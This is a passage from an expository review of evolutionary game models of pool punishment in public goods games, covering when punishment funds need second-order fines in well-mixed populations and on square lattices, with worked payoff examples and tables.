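For large M and strong imitation, pool punishers therefore dominate the compulsory game only if **b(N − 1) > 2(c + g)**. With the values of Sigmund and colleagues, the left side is 2.8 and the right side is 3.4, so defectors dominate. Indirect transitions through a population of cooperators don't change the condition, because they are even less likely than direct ones.

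For M = 100 and s = 1, the exact formula gives a lone defector about a 6 in 10¹¹ chance of taking over a population of punishers, and a lone punisher about a 2 in 10²⁴ chance of taking over a population of defectors. The population therefore spends almost all of its time in defection, although a takeover in either direction would take an enormous number of newcomers.

Song and colleagues use a related test called risk dominance, which compares two strategies across all possible group compositions. In the five-player example, a pool punisher's payoff averages −0.2 and a defector's averages 0.1 over groups with zero to four other punishers and no cooperators. Setting the two averages equal gives the same condition, b(N − 1) = 2(c + g).

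The compulsory result therefore depends on the values that Sigmund and colleagues chose. With a fine of 0.86 per punisher instead of 0.7, or with groups of six instead of five, pool punishers would have the larger long-run share. A population that starts out defecting would still take an astronomically long time, on average, to switch to pool punishment. Over any realistic period, the outcome of a compulsory game therefore depends on whether enough punishers are present at the start. When players can opt out, the same population needs only a handful of newcomers to make the switch.

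One matrix in *Social Control and the Social Contract* gives a different reason for the defectors' victory, but it appears to contain an error. For the compulsory game, it gives each newcomer a one-in-three chance of turning pool punishers into cooperators, despite the second-order fine. The chance should be zero, as the paper has it for the voluntary game, because in both games a cooperator among punishers earns −0.8 while the punishers earn 1.3.

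### What stability costs

Once everyone belongs to the fund, each player earns (r − 1)c − g, or 1.3 in the example. Peer punishers in a population without defectors earn the full 2.

The next table gives average long-run incomes in the voluntary game for 100 players, under strong imitation and rare exploration.

| Punishers in the game | Whom the fund fines | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
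| Pool punishers | Defectors | 1.04 |
| Pool punishers | Defectors and cooperators | 1.30 |
| Pool and peer punishers | Defectors | 1.95 |
| Pool and peer punishers | Everyone who does not pay | 1.30 |

If a fund is the only means of punishment, fining cooperators who don't pay into it makes everyone better off. If peer punishers are also available, the same rule lowers average income by a third, because it lets the fund displace peer punishment, which reduces income less. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* sums this up as "Efficiency is traded for stability." No player can recover the lost income alone, because the income of anyone who stops paying drops from 1.3 to −0.8.

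The fund could become even more wasteful without collapsing. Non-participants earn 1, so the fee could rise from 0.7 to almost 1 and members would still earn slightly more than they do. The paper notes that fining cooperators may add to the fee, but says the results hold as long as members earn more than non-participants. That condition is enough in this example but not in general, because the fines must also exceed c + g. With groups of eight, a fine of 0.2 per punisher and an outside income of 0.5, members would earn more than non-participants up to a fee of 1.5, but defectors would displace them once the fee passed about 0.4.

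The fund is costly, but it keeps punishment stable under much more random behavior than peer punishment can withstand. In simulations with an imitation strength of 10, peer punishers lost control when about 1 per cent of updates were random switches, while pool punishers who fined cooperators withstood much higher rates. If random switching keeps 5 per cent of players defecting, a peer punisher earns 0.14 less than a cooperator. When 90 per cent of players are pool punishers, each earns 1.82 more than a cooperator, regardless of how many others defect.

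The fund also fails when players explore, or switch strategies at random, very often. Pool punishers can tolerate defectors only up to a tenth of participants, and beyond that players prefer to stay out of the game. In the compulsory game, random switching sometimes produces enough punishers to establish the fund, but it also breaks the fund up, and defectors dominate.

### Who controls the fund

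*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* leaves open how people set up the fund and "who guards the guardians". Its model also assumes that punishers never fine people for contributing. Sigmund and colleagues think this misuse is less likely with a fund than with individual punishers. They cite an experiment in which players voted beforehand on whom the group could punish, and punishment of contributors became very rare. That experiment used peer punishment, so it supports their view of funds only indirectly.

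Fines can also stabilize a fund that does nothing useful. Consider a fund whose members each pay in 0.7, contribute nothing to the project, and fine everyone else, including contributors. When all players belong to it, each earns −0.7. A player who stops paying loses 2.8 in fines, and one who contributes to the project instead of paying into the fund loses 3.8. In a compulsory game, this fund would therefore be as secure against single newcomers as a useful one. In a voluntary game it would not last, because anyone who left the game would earn 1. The freedom to leave therefore limits how badly a fund can treat its members, as well as helping good funds to start.

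Even that safeguard works only if people outside the game don't punish contributors. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) reviews experiments that found punishment of contributors to be widespread. It also describes a model of voluntary public goods games that allowed every kind of peer punishment. In that model, most of those who punished contributors were non-participants, and the punishment kept cooperators from displacing them. If non-participants could fine the first pool punishers in the same way, they would block the only way the fund can start.

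## Well-mixed models that do without the second-order fine

In the standard well-mixed models, a pool punisher earns g less than a cooperator, and fining cooperators closes that gap. Two other things could close it. Written out in full, the difference between the two payoffs is

pool punisher's payoff − cooperator's payoff = −g + (extra contributions that the payment draws from others) + (rewards for paying) + (fines for not paying).

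The standard models set the second and third terms to zero, so only the fines can outweigh the fee. Some later models make one of these terms positive, and in two of those models the fund survives without fining cooperators.

### A fund that players can see

*Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) changes the order of events. Players first decide whether to pay the fee, then learn whether anyone in their group has paid it, and then decide whether to contribute to the project. This allows a new strategy, the opportunist, who never pays the fee and contributes only if the group has a fund. The model leaves out two other strategies, contributing only when there is no fund and paying the fee without contributing, because both die out when imitation is strong.

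The game is others-only, and the fund fines only players who don't contribute to the project. The fine b is flat, so one player paying into the fund is enough to impose it in full. Because b exceeds the contribution c, players lose less by contributing than by being fined whenever a fund exists.

Take a large population made up only of opportunists and pool punishers, with r = 3, c = 1, g = 0.7, b = 1.5 and groups of five. A pool punisher's group always has a fund, so everyone in it contributes and the punisher earns 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of its four co-players has paid, and nothing otherwise. If opportunists make up a share u of the population, none of the co-players has paid with probability u^(N − 1), and an opportunist earns (rc − c)(1 − u^(N − 1)) on average. The two strategies earn the same when

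u = [g/(rc − c)]^(1/(N − 1)).

Here the equilibrium share of opportunists is the fourth root of 0.35, or 77 per cent. With fewer opportunists, nearly every group has a fund, so paying for it is a waste of money. With more, many groups have no fund and paying becomes worthwhile. The population therefore returns to this mixture after a disturbance.

The next table gives each strategy's payoff in this mixture.

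| Strategy | If a co-player has paid (65% of games) | If no co-player has paid (35%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool punisher | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Opportunist | 2 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Defector | 1.5 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cooperator | 2 | −1 | 0.95 |

A cooperator still earns 0.7 more than a pool punisher if someone else has paid. But if nobody else has, the punisher's fee turns four opportunists into contributors, which is worth 3 to the punisher. Nobody else pays in 35 per cent of games, so the fee brings in 1.05 on average and costs 0.7. Defectors do worse than opportunists because they pay fines, and cooperators do worse because they contribute even when nobody else does. If the game is voluntary, non-participants, who earn 1, also do worse than opportunists.

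The fund can also get started when participation is compulsory, because opportunists take the role that non-participants have in the standard model. Among defectors there is no fund, so an opportunist behaves like a defector and earns the same. A single opportunist therefore takes over a population of 100 by drift with a probability of 1 per cent. A pool punisher who then appears earns 1.3 while most of the others earn nothing, and its strategy spreads. In a large population that mixes opportunists with defectors, paying the fee is profitable once the share of opportunists exceeds (c + g)/(rc), or 57 per cent.

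Schoenmakers and colleagues simulated 100 players and found the predicted mixture when the imitation strength s was above about 1. When s was below about 0.1, payoffs influenced imitation too little for any strategy to remain the most common.

### What visibility alone cannot do

This model has no second-order fine, but only 23 per cent of the players pay the fee, and 27 per cent of groups have no payer and produce nothing. When Schoenmakers and colleagues added a fine for not paying the fee, pool punishers took over the whole population. The average income stayed at 1.3, because the extra fees used up what the extra contributions brought in.

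If the payers in a group split a single fee of 0.7, average income does rise without a second-order fine, to 1.65, and the share of opportunists falls to 65 per cent. With the fine, everyone pays 0.14 and earns 1.86. In this model, the fund survives without the second-order fine, but the fine makes everyone pay.

The flat fine matters because it lets one player's fee of 0.7 fund a fine of 1.5 on each of four others. In groups of 50, the formula gives a share of payers of 2 per cent, or about one per group, and that one payer is enough to keep the other 49 contributing to the public good.

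Sigmund and colleagues assumed instead that each pool punisher adds 0.7 to the fine. A single pool punisher then deters nobody, because 0.7 is less than the contribution of 1, so a visible fund needs two to be a deterrent. Schoenmakers and colleagues also derived payoffs for fines of this kind. Under their equations, with the values that Sigmund and colleagues used (r = 3, c = 1, g = b = 0.7 and N = 5), opportunists earn more than pool punishers in every mixture of the two, so the fund disappears even though it is visible. A stable mixture would require a fee below 0.57.

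At other parameter values, pool punishment can persist without the second-order fine. Schoenmakers and colleagues simulated groups of ten with a fee of 0.3 and a fine of 0.6 per payer, and pool punishers persisted even in the compulsory game. Their equations predict a stable mixture with about 69 per cent opportunists. But pool punishers can spread among opportunists only once they exceed about 7 per cent, so a compulsory game can also remain without a fund.

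Players also need to know that the fund exists. An opportunist who is unaware of it defects and pays the fine. A lone pool punisher among opportunists receives contributions only from those who know about the fund, and these contributions cover its costs only if more than 57 per cent of the opportunists know. The mixture of punishers and opportunists must also resist invasion by cooperators and non-participants, which raises the share who must know to roughly three-quarters of the population in the paper's example.

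### A fund that pays back what it does not spend

Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, objected to funds in which the same fee pays for any number of fines. In this model, the punishment fund has a budget, like the project. The fund multiplies every fee by a factor *h*, spends a fraction *a* of the total on fining cooperators, and spends the rest on fining defectors. Each amount is divided among the offenders of that kind, so the fine per offender grows with the number of payers and shrinks with the number of offenders.

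The model has two versions. In the first, money that the fund has no reason to spend is lost. This version needs its second-order fine. With groups of nine, c = g = 1, h = 5 and a = 0.5, a lone cooperator among eight pool punishers saves a fee of 1 but pays a fine of 20. Pool punishers die out when a is close to zero, because cooperators then go almost unpunished, and when a is close to one, because defectors do. In *The evolution of punishing institutions*, an earlier version of the work that treats the alternative only in a supplement, Salahshour (2020) concluded that such a fund must punish both kinds of free-rider.

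The second version returns unspent money to the people who paid the fee. The share meant for fining defectors goes back to the payers if their group contains no defectors, and the share meant for fining cooperators goes back if it contains no cooperators. With these refunds, pool punishers can prevail even at a = 0, when cooperators are not fined.

The payers survive because the refund includes the multiplied amount. With h = 5, a fee of 1 returns 5 in a group without defectors. If a share y of a large population defects and a = 0, a pool punisher's average payoff exceeds a cooperator's by

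g[h(1 − y)^(N − 1) − 1].

With groups of nine, this is positive as long as fewer than 18 per cent of players defect, and it reaches 4 when nobody does. If the fund only returned the fee (h = 1), a pool punisher would earn the same as a cooperator in a group without defectors and less in any other group. Cooperators could then replace pool punishers through drift, as they can replace peer punishers. The multiplier makes the fee profitable when defectors are rare, and only players who pay the fee receive the return. A real police fund couldn't repay five times its fees in years with few offences unless it had money from elsewhere.

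How players reproduce also matters. Salahshour's simulations start with equal numbers of each strategy, so half of the players defect and only one pool punisher in 256 is in a group without defectors. At that point the average pool punisher earns 0.98 less than the average cooperator. But in this model a player's number of offspring is proportional to the exponential of its payoff from a single game, so rare high payoffs have a large effect. With r = h = 5, a pool punisher in a group without defectors earns 8, and e⁸ is about 3,000. Those few groups produce most of the pool punishers' offspring. Under the imitation rule of Sigmund and colleagues, where players compare averages over many games, pool punishers would at first decline relative to cooperators.

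### When defectors have a fund too

Salahshour also lets defectors pay into a fund of their own, which fines contributors and, if a is above zero, defectors who don't pay into it. Defectors who do pay into it are known as antisocial punishers. Their fund follows the same rules as the pool punishers' fund, including the refund, so the punishment rules favor neither side.

Whether pool punishers or antisocial punishers take over depends largely on the factor r. In a group made up only of pool punishers, each player earns (r − 1)c more than in a group made up only of antisocial punishers, because only pool punishers contribute to the project. Salahshour found that, from an equal start, pool punishers took over when both r and h were high, while a high h and a low r led to antisocial punishment. In the version without refunds, a very low fee favored antisocial punishers and a very high one prevented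 either fund from forming. Pool punishers did best with a fee about as large as the contribution.

These outcomes depend on the equal start. When r is below the group size, a population made up entirely of defectors, antisocial punishers or pool punishers is stable once established, with or without refunds. A few pool punishers therefore can't spread among defectors. The refund can sustain a fund without the second-order fine, but it doesn't explain how the fund came to have so many payers.

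### Rewards that bring the first punishers in

Sasaki and colleagues wanted to explain that first step in very large populations, where a few pool punishers normally can't spread even if the punishment fund fines cooperators. They added a second fund that pays rewards. A rewarder pays 1 into the project and 1 into the reward fund. The reward fund doubles the money and divides it among everyone who contributed to the project, and pool punishers receive a double share.

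In their main example, groups have five members, r is 3 and the fee g is only 0.1. Each pool punisher adds 0.16 to the fine on every defector and every cooperator, so this model does include second-order punishment. Rewarders pay no fine.

Suppose four members of a group are rewarders. If the fifth is a cooperator, it collects 1.6 from the reward fund. If it is a pool punisher, it collects a double share of 2.67, which leaves 2.57 after the fee. If it is a rewarder, it collects 2 and keeps 1 after its own payment. The project pays all three the same, so the pool punisher does best. At this stage, its advantage over the cooperator comes mostly from the bonus, because one punisher's fine is small.

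The compulsory game then runs as follows:

1. Defectors displace cooperators, as usual.
2. Rewarders displace defectors. A lone rewarder among defectors is the only player entitled to a reward, so it gets back 2 for the 1 it paid in. This gain of 1 exceeds the 0.4 it loses by contributing to the project.
3. Cooperators displace rewarders, because they collect rewards without paying for them, and the cycle starts again.
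4. While this cycle turns, the bonus allows rare pool punishers to multiply. Their fines drive out the cooperators, and they go on to displace the rewarders, who earn less.

In one simulation, pool punishers started at 0.01 per cent of the population and took it over. If the game is voluntary, rewarders first replace the non-participants, and the remaining steps are the same. Without the reward fund, pool punishers need a large initial share of the population. In two runs of the voluntary game, they died out when they started at 25.97 per cent and took over when they started at 25.98 per cent.

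The bonus disappears along with the rewarders who paid for it. Only the second-order fine then protects the fund, because a lone cooperator among four pool punishers saves 0.1 by not paying into the fund but loses 0.64 to the fine. When Sasaki and colleagues removed this fine, cooperators displaced the pool punishers again. The compulsory game then cycled endlessly through cooperators, defectors, rewarders and pool punishers. In the voluntary game, the population spent long periods with almost nobody taking part. Rewards can repeatedly restore a lost fund, but in this model it lasts only if cooperators are fined.

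### What chance does for cooperators

In a finite population, a strategy can also disappear by chance, which theorists call demographic noise. Ishikawa and Fontanari studied its effect on a fund that fines cooperators too little. In their example, groups have 50 members and a cooperator's fine is only half the shared fee, so in an infinite population cooperators replace the fund's contributors, and defectors then replace the cooperators.

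In 10,000 simulation runs, with populations of between 100 and 20,000 players and half of them pool punishers at the start, pool punishers never took over. Cooperators often did, and the defectors died out. The pool punishers first made defectors very rare, and sometimes the last defector disappeared before the punishment fund collapsed. When the fund did collapse, no defectors were left to exploit the cooperators.

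Cooperators were most likely to win when they started out rare, because the fund then took longer to collapse and had more time to remove defectors. They were almost certain to win if their starting share was 0.2 × M^(−0.15), which is 10 per cent in a population of 100 and 5 per cent in a population of 10,000. This share shrinks so slowly as the population grows that chance still matters in very large populations.

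The cooperators' victory is fragile because a single defector could take over their population, and it lasts in the simulations because no new strategy is ever introduced. Ishikawa and Fontanari therefore don't regard chance as a robust way to maintain cooperation. Chance also helps only the cooperators who don't pay into the punishment fund.

With a sufficient fine of 0.6 on cooperators, chance changed the outcome only when the population started very close to the boundary between success and failure. Of four runs that started there, pool punishers won two, cooperators one and defectors one.

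The position of that boundary was also surprising, because starting with more cooperators and fewer defectors can destroy the fund. When pool punishers started at 25 per cent of the population, they won if cooperators started at 10 per cent and defectors made up the rest, but defectors won if cooperators started at 30 per cent. Pool punishers need a larger share to beat cooperators than to beat defectors.

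### Which assumptions each model drops

The standard argument that the fund needs a second-order fine rests on these assumptions about a well-mixed population:

- **Fixed behavior:** players decide whether to contribute without knowing whether their group has a fund.
- **No return on the fee:** paying it brings no refund, bonus or other income that cooperators don't also receive.
- **Average payoffs:** players compare what strategies earn over many games, so a steady gap of g decides which one spreads.
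- **A supply of defectors:** defectors never disappear for good, so they can take over once cooperators have replaced the punishers.
- **Full mixing:** every player is equally likely to meet and to copy every other.

| Model | Assumption it drops | Does the fund last without a second-order fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Schoenmakers and colleagues | Fixed behavior | Yes, with a minority paying, if the fine is strong enough for its cost |
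| Salahshour, unspent money lost | Average payoffs | No |
| Salahshour, unspent money returned | No return on the fee; average payoffs | Yes, if enough players pay at the start |
| Sasaki and colleagues | No return on the fee, while rewarders last | No, it comes and goes |
| Ishikawa and Fontanari | A supply of defectors | No, and cooperators can outlive it |

Well-mixed populations therefore do not always need a second-order fine. They need one if paying the fee neither changes what other players do nor earns the payer anything. In each of the two well-mixed models where the fund lasts without the fine, one of these conditions does not hold.

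## How pool punishers survive on a lattice without fining cooperators

These models all assume full mixing. If players instead meet and copy only their neighbors, pool punishers can survive without a second-order fine, even though paying the fee still earns them nothing and changes nobody's behavior. Szolnoki and colleagues used simulations on a square lattice to find the conditions under which they survive.

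### The game on the lattice

Each player takes part in five overlapping games, and players compare their total payoffs. In every game, contributors pay 1 into the project and pool punishers also pay the fee g, while a defector pays the flat fine b only if the group contains a pool punisher. If a cooperator and a punisher have equally generous neighbours, the punisher therefore earns 5g less. With a noise level K of 0.5 and a fee of 0.1, a punisher who compares payoffs with such a cooperator has a 73 per cent chance of becoming a cooperator, while the cooperator would have a 27 per cent chance of becoming a punisher. With a fee of 0.01, the chances are nearly equal, at 52.5 and 47.5 per cent.

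Without defectors, the gap is exactly 5g everywhere on the lattice, so every contest between a cooperator and a punisher has the same odds, and the fixation formula for well-mixed populations applies. One cooperator on a large lattice full of punishers takes it over with probability 1 − exp(−5g/K), which is 63 per cent for a fee of 0.1 and 10 per cent for a fee of 0.01. One punisher among cooperators has practically no chance of taking over. The lattice does not protect punishers in direct contact with cooperators. It can help them only while defectors are present, because punishers do better against defectors than cooperators do.

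### Why punishers need one another

Even without punishment, cooperators do better on a lattice than in a well-mixed population, where r has to exceed the group size of five. On the square lattice, according to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), cooperators die out if r is below 3.74, coexist with defectors between 3.74 and 5.49, and eliminate them above 5.49. Cooperators survive by forming compact clusters, in which they mostly share the proceeds with one another. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, found the same kind of survival on honeycomb and triangular lattices and on random networks where everyone has four neighbours. In all of these, less noise in imitation lowered the r that cooperators needed.

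Pool punishers can form clusters too, and the defectors next to them pay fines. The following table compares neighbours' total payoffs over five games in a few arrangements, with r = 2, g = 0.01 and b = 0.7. These payoffs follow from the rules above.

| Arrangement | Contributor's payoff | Neighbouring defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One punisher alone among defectors | −3.05 | −0.6 |
| Punishers along a straight border with defectors | 2.15 | 0 |
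| Punisher at the corner of a step in that border, next to the defector in the notch | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Cooperators along a straight border, with no punishers nearby | 2.2 | 2.8 |

A lone punisher pays for five projects and gets little back, so it soon stops punishing. Punishers along a straight border earn far more than the defectors they face. Cooperators there would earn slightly more than punishers, but the defectors facing them pay no fines and earn more still. At r = 2, cooperators therefore lose ground to defectors even along a straight border, where contributors do best.

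Borders don't stay straight, though, and where the edge of a cluster has a step, the punisher at the corner touches two defectors, and the defector in the notch touches two punishers whose contributions it can exploit. At r = 2, punishers earn more than defectors along a straight border if the fine b exceeds 0.15 + 1.25g, but in the notch b must exceed 0.75 + 1.25g. Real borders have both straight stretches and notches, so the fine at which punishers stop being displaced by defectors should lie between these two values. In simulations with a fee of 0.01, it lies between 0.6 and 0.7.

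The factor of 1.25 is the ratio of fees to fines. In both positions the punisher pays five fees, while the defector pays four fines because one of its five groups contains no punisher. Raising the fee by 0.1 therefore requires raising the fine by 0.125. Szolnoki and colleagues found the same trade-off in low-noise simulations, where the boundary between universal defection and universal pool punishment was a straight line along which the fee rises four-fifths as fast as the fine. A higher r moves this boundary towards lower fines. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, which treats the flat fine analytically, also finds that a mild fine leaves a structured population prone to defection and a strong one does not.

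### What happens as the fine rises

At r = 2, cooperators cannot survive against defectors on their own. With a fee of only 0.01, the population goes through the following states as the fine increases:

1. Only defectors survive.
2. Compact clusters of punishers hold out among the defectors. Cooperators die out, and the punishers' share grows with the fine.
3. Only punishers survive.
4. All three strategies coexist.

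All three changes happen gradually and between fines of 0.6 and 0.7. The last state then continues however high the fine is.

A heavier fine brings defectors back because it also brings back cooperators, whom defectors displace. Cooperators in turn displace punishers by saving the fee, and punishers displace defectors with the help of the fine. This is cyclic dominance, as in rock-paper-scissors. Patches of each strategy move across the lattice, so any given place passes through all three strategies in turn. Because players react only to their neighbours, and with some randomness, different parts of the lattice go through the cycle at different times, and the shares in the whole population stay roughly constant. Szabó and Fáth describe the same behaviour in the plain rock-paper-scissors game on a square lattice, where oscillations in the overall shares die away.

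The compulsory well-mixed game has the first two steps of this cycle but not the third, because a few punishers scattered among defectors get no return on their contributions. On the lattice, a cluster of punishers can spread into areas occupied by defectors.

At r = 2, cooperators depend on this advance by the punishers. Cooperators constantly lose ground to defectors and can replace it only by taking ground from punishers. If the fine is low, punishers advance too slowly to make up for these losses, and the cooperators die out. A higher fine lowers defectors' income near punishers, which also helps nearby cooperators.

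### Why a heavier fine can leave fewer punishers

Once the cycle is running, the punishers' share falls steadily as the fine rises. A simple calculation for rock-paper-scissors games, which Szabó and Fáth explain in their review, shows why. Let w₁ be the rate at which defectors displace cooperators, w₂ the rate at which cooperators displace punishers, and w₃ the rate at which punishers displace defectors. In a well-mixed population with fixed rates, the three can coexist in these proportions:

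- punishers: w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)
- defectors: w₂/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)
- cooperators: w₃/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Each strategy's share of the population depends on how fast the strategy it displaces invades the third. If the three rates are equal, each strategy has a third of the population. If a heavier fine doubles w₃, the rate at which punishers displace defectors, cooperators rise to a half, and punishers and defectors fall to a quarter each. With fewer defectors, cooperators lose less ground, so more of them remain to displace punishers.

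Simulations of several three-strategy games on lattices respond in the same direction, although the exact shares differ. Ecologists call a related effect the "survival of the weakest". *Predominance of the weakest species in Lotka-Volterra and May-Leonard implementations* (2019) defines the weakest species as the one with a reduced predation rate, and notes that earlier work had found this species to be the most abundant in the simpler of the paper's two models.

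In the cyclic state at r = 2, raising the fee can even increase the number of punishers. If a higher fee halves w₃ and leaves the other rates at 1, punishers and defectors each make up 40 per cent of the population and cooperators make up 20 per cent. But a higher fee also makes it easier for cooperators to displace punishers, so the net effect depends on which change is larger.

On the lattice, at r = 2 and with a heavy fine, raising the fee shifts the population abruptly from the three-strategy cycle to universal pool punishment, and then to universal defection. Punishers take over only when conditions are bearable for them but too harsh for cooperators. Szolnoki and colleagues describe this parameter region as strongly limited.

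The stages at lower fines also depend on the fee. At a fee of 0.1, no range of fines makes universal pool punishment the stable state. Such a range reappears at fees above 0.113. The range in which punishers and defectors coexist shrinks steadily as the fee grows and disappears at 0.212. Above that fee, raising the fine moves the population directly from all defectors to all punishers.

### Competing for the defectors' ground

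At r = 3.8, just above the benchmark of 3.74, cooperators can survive without punishers. They earn more than defectors along a straight border (8.68 against 5.32) but less at a step (6.4 against 7.6), so they gain ground in some places and lose it in others. The two end up coexisting, with about one cooperator for every two defectors. Pool punishers pay more than these cooperators but can still replace them.

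Pool punishers can displace cooperators indirectly, by competing better against defectors. Punishers and cooperators form separate clusters, with defectors filling the space between them, so each cluster gains or loses ground only against defectors. If punishers gain more ground than cooperators do, they gradually take over the space that contributors can hold, and the cooperators disappear. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) first described this indirect territorial competition in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, using a model with peer punishers. In their simulations, small clusters formed quickly from a random start, and punishers soon took over ground that cooperators had lost to defectors.

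The payoffs at the border give a rough idea of when pool punishers win such a competition. Compared with a cooperator in the same place, a punisher pays 5g more and costs the neighbouring defector 4b. Its position relative to the defector is therefore better than the cooperator's if b exceeds 1.25g. For a fee of 0.1, this means a fine of only 0.125. The requirement is so much lower than at r = 2 because punishers at r = 3.8 don't need the fine to survive against defectors. They need it to do better than cooperators who can survive anyway. (The estimate covers only straight and stepped borders, and defectors who touch fewer punishers pay fewer fines.)

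In the simulations, punishers die out if the fine is below a threshold that rises with the fee. Above it, they replace the cooperators. The change is sudden because whichever type of contributor does even slightly better against defectors eventually displaces the other. Punishers and defectors then coexist over a range of fines, and a heavier fine within that range increases the punishers' share and reduces the defectors' share. For a given fee, defection is lowest at the upper end of this range.

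Beyond that point, cooperators return. What follows depends on the fee:

| Fine at r = 3.8 | Survivors with a fee of 0.05 | Survivors with a fee of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Cooperators and defectors | Cooperators and defectors |
| Higher | Punishers and defectors | Punishers and defectors |
| Higher still | All three | All three |
| Highest | All three | Cooperators and defectors |

With a fee of 0.1, too heavy a fine eliminates the punishers and leaves the population as it would have been without a fund. Peer punishment has no such upper limit on the fine in the comparable lattice model, where a heavy enough fine always eliminates defectors.

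### An alliance of defectors and punishers

When cooperators first return at r = 3.8, the fine is still too low for punishers to clear defectors from their own territory, so punishers and defectors coexist in a stable mixture. This mixture, rather than punishers alone, forms a cycle with cooperators and pure defectors. According to the review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), defectors displace cooperators, cooperators displace the mixture, and the mixture displaces pure defectors.

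Cooperators who enter the mixture of punishers and defectors spread there because nearby punishers protect them and they don't pay the fee. Once they have replaced the punishers, nobody fines the defectors, who then overrun the cooperators. Punisher clusters can then grow into the area that contains only defectors, but they can't remove all of them, so the mixture forms again. Defectors inside and outside the mixture follow the same strategy and differ only in whether there are punishers among them.

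For this reason, the shares of the three strategies don't fully describe a population on a lattice. Two populations could have the same shares while one runs through the simple cycle and the other through the cycle with the alliance. As the fine rises, the cycle with the alliance turns into the simple cycle so smoothly that Szolnoki and colleagues could see the change only in pictures of the lattice, and could not locate it from the shares or even from statistics on neighbouring pairs.

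The alliance also appears at r = 3.5, where cooperators can't survive without punishers. With a fee of 0.01, the sequence there is much like that at r = 2, but without a stage in which everyone is a punisher. With a fee of 0.4, it is the most complicated one in the study:

| Fine at r = 3.5 and a fee of 0.4 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Only defectors |
| Up to 0.607 | Punishers and defectors |
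| 0.607 to 0.660 | All three, in a cycle with the alliance |
| Above 0.660 | Punishers and defectors |
| Higher, up to 1.30 | Either only punishers or only defectors |
| Above 1.30 | All three, in the simple cycle |

### When the cycle breaks down

The state just below a fine of 1.30 is the only one in this table that depends on chance. The shares of the three strategies swing up and down, and the swings become longer and wider until one strategy dies out. If cooperators die out first, punishers face only defectors and take over the lattice. If punishers die out first, cooperators can no longer gain territory from them, and defectors take over. Szolnoki and colleagues call this outcome fixation.

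Raising the fine across this range can sharply reduce the number of contributors. At fines somewhat below the range, almost everyone is a punisher and therefore contributes. Just above 1.30, almost everyone is a defector, although all three strategies persist.

When the fine is just above 1.30, small islands of punishers and cooperators lie scattered among the defectors. The punishers' islands grow, while the cooperators' islands shrink and mostly vanish. Cooperators survive only where a growing island of punishers reaches them in time. Cooperation then spreads quickly through that island. Defectors break the new cooperators' territory into fragments, which shrink until another island of punishers comes near. At slightly lower fines, these encounters are too infrequent to sustain the cycle, and either the punishers or the cooperators die out.

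Too high a fee also eliminates the punishers at all three values of r. At r = 2 and r = 3.5, the highest fee at which punishers can survive rises roughly in proportion to the fine, and above it only defectors remain. At r = 3.8, too high a fee leaves both cooperators and defectors. A fee of 0.1 combined with a heavy fine is enough to eliminate the punishers there, whereas at r = 3.5 they can survive with a fee of 0.4 and a fine above 1.30. The better cooperators do on their own, the harder it is for punishers to survive. When r is above 5.49, cooperators eliminate defectors without help, so a fund is unnecessary.

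Later papers sometimes state the result more broadly. *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (2023) says that a structured population can solve the problem of second-order free-riding "automatically". In the lattice model, local interaction removes the need for a second-order fine only for some combinations of r, fee and fine, and in most of those the second-order free-riders survive as one of the three strategies in the cycle. Szolnoki and colleagues expected their results to hold for other networks and group sizes, based on earlier work on similar games, but they simulated pool punishment only on the square lattice with groups of five.

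### Why the size of the lattice matters

Some of these states are easy to miss in a simulation. Szolnoki and colleagues give an example with r = 2, a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79. They placed the three strategies at random on a lattice of 390 by 390 players, or about 152,000. Each player had, on average, one chance per round to change strategy, and after 1,000 rounds only punishers were left. This result could be misread as showing that pool punishment wins at these values.

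They then started the same lattice from large blocks of each strategy, arranged so that every pair of strategies shared a border. This time the population settled into the three-strategy cycle. To find out which result was stable, they put both end states side by side on one lattice. The cycle took over the punishers' half.

The random start failed because the cycle takes time to form. In a random mixture at these values, cooperators decline before there are any large areas of punishers for them to invade, and on a small lattice they die out at this stage. On a larger lattice, a few cooperators are more likely to survive somewhere until the cycle forms, and it can then spread to the rest of the lattice. At these values, a random start gives a reliable answer only if the side of the lattice exceeds 1,500, or more than 2.25 million players in total.

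The cycle with the alliance is even harder to reach. At r = 3.5, random starts almost never produced it, even on lattices with sides above 5,000 (more than 25 million players). The cooperators died out, leaving a mixture of defectors and punishers that looked like the final state. But a block of about 10 by 10 cooperators was enough to invade that mixture and, after a long time, start the cycle.

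*Statistical physics of human cooperation* points out that some strategies can survive only in combination with others, and that these combinations take different lengths of time to form. A random start therefore gives every strategy the same amount of space but not the same chance, although researchers often justify random starts by saying that the chances are equal. The review recommends dividing a large lattice into boxes with different sets of strategies, blocking imitation between the boxes until each has settled, and then removing the barriers to see which state expands. Szolnoki and colleagues used this method for their phase diagrams, with lattices of up to 5,000 by 5,000 players and runs of up to ten million rounds.

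The stable states they report are therefore those of very large populations. A community of a few thousand people could end up in a different state, and in the example above the fund does better on the small lattice than on the large one. That advantage depends on the absence of exploration. If players occasionally tried another strategy at random, a cooperator would sooner or later appear among the punishers, and with a fee of 0.1 it would have a 63 per cent chance of replacing them all. A single defector could then overrun the cooperators, as it can in the simulations when r is low. No punishers would be left by then, and defectors would very rarely copy a lone punisher who appeared among them. On a small lattice, rare exploration would thus tend to produce the same outcome as in the compulsory well-mixed game. The cycle avoids this only if the lattice is large enough for punishers to survive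 in some places while they are losing in others.

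## The size of fine at which local interaction protects punishers

Simulations have to be rerun for every new combination of r, g and b. In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki instead derived a formula for the fine at which pool punishers can begin to spread among defectors. They used the same game as on the lattice, including the flat fine b.

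### Three simplifications

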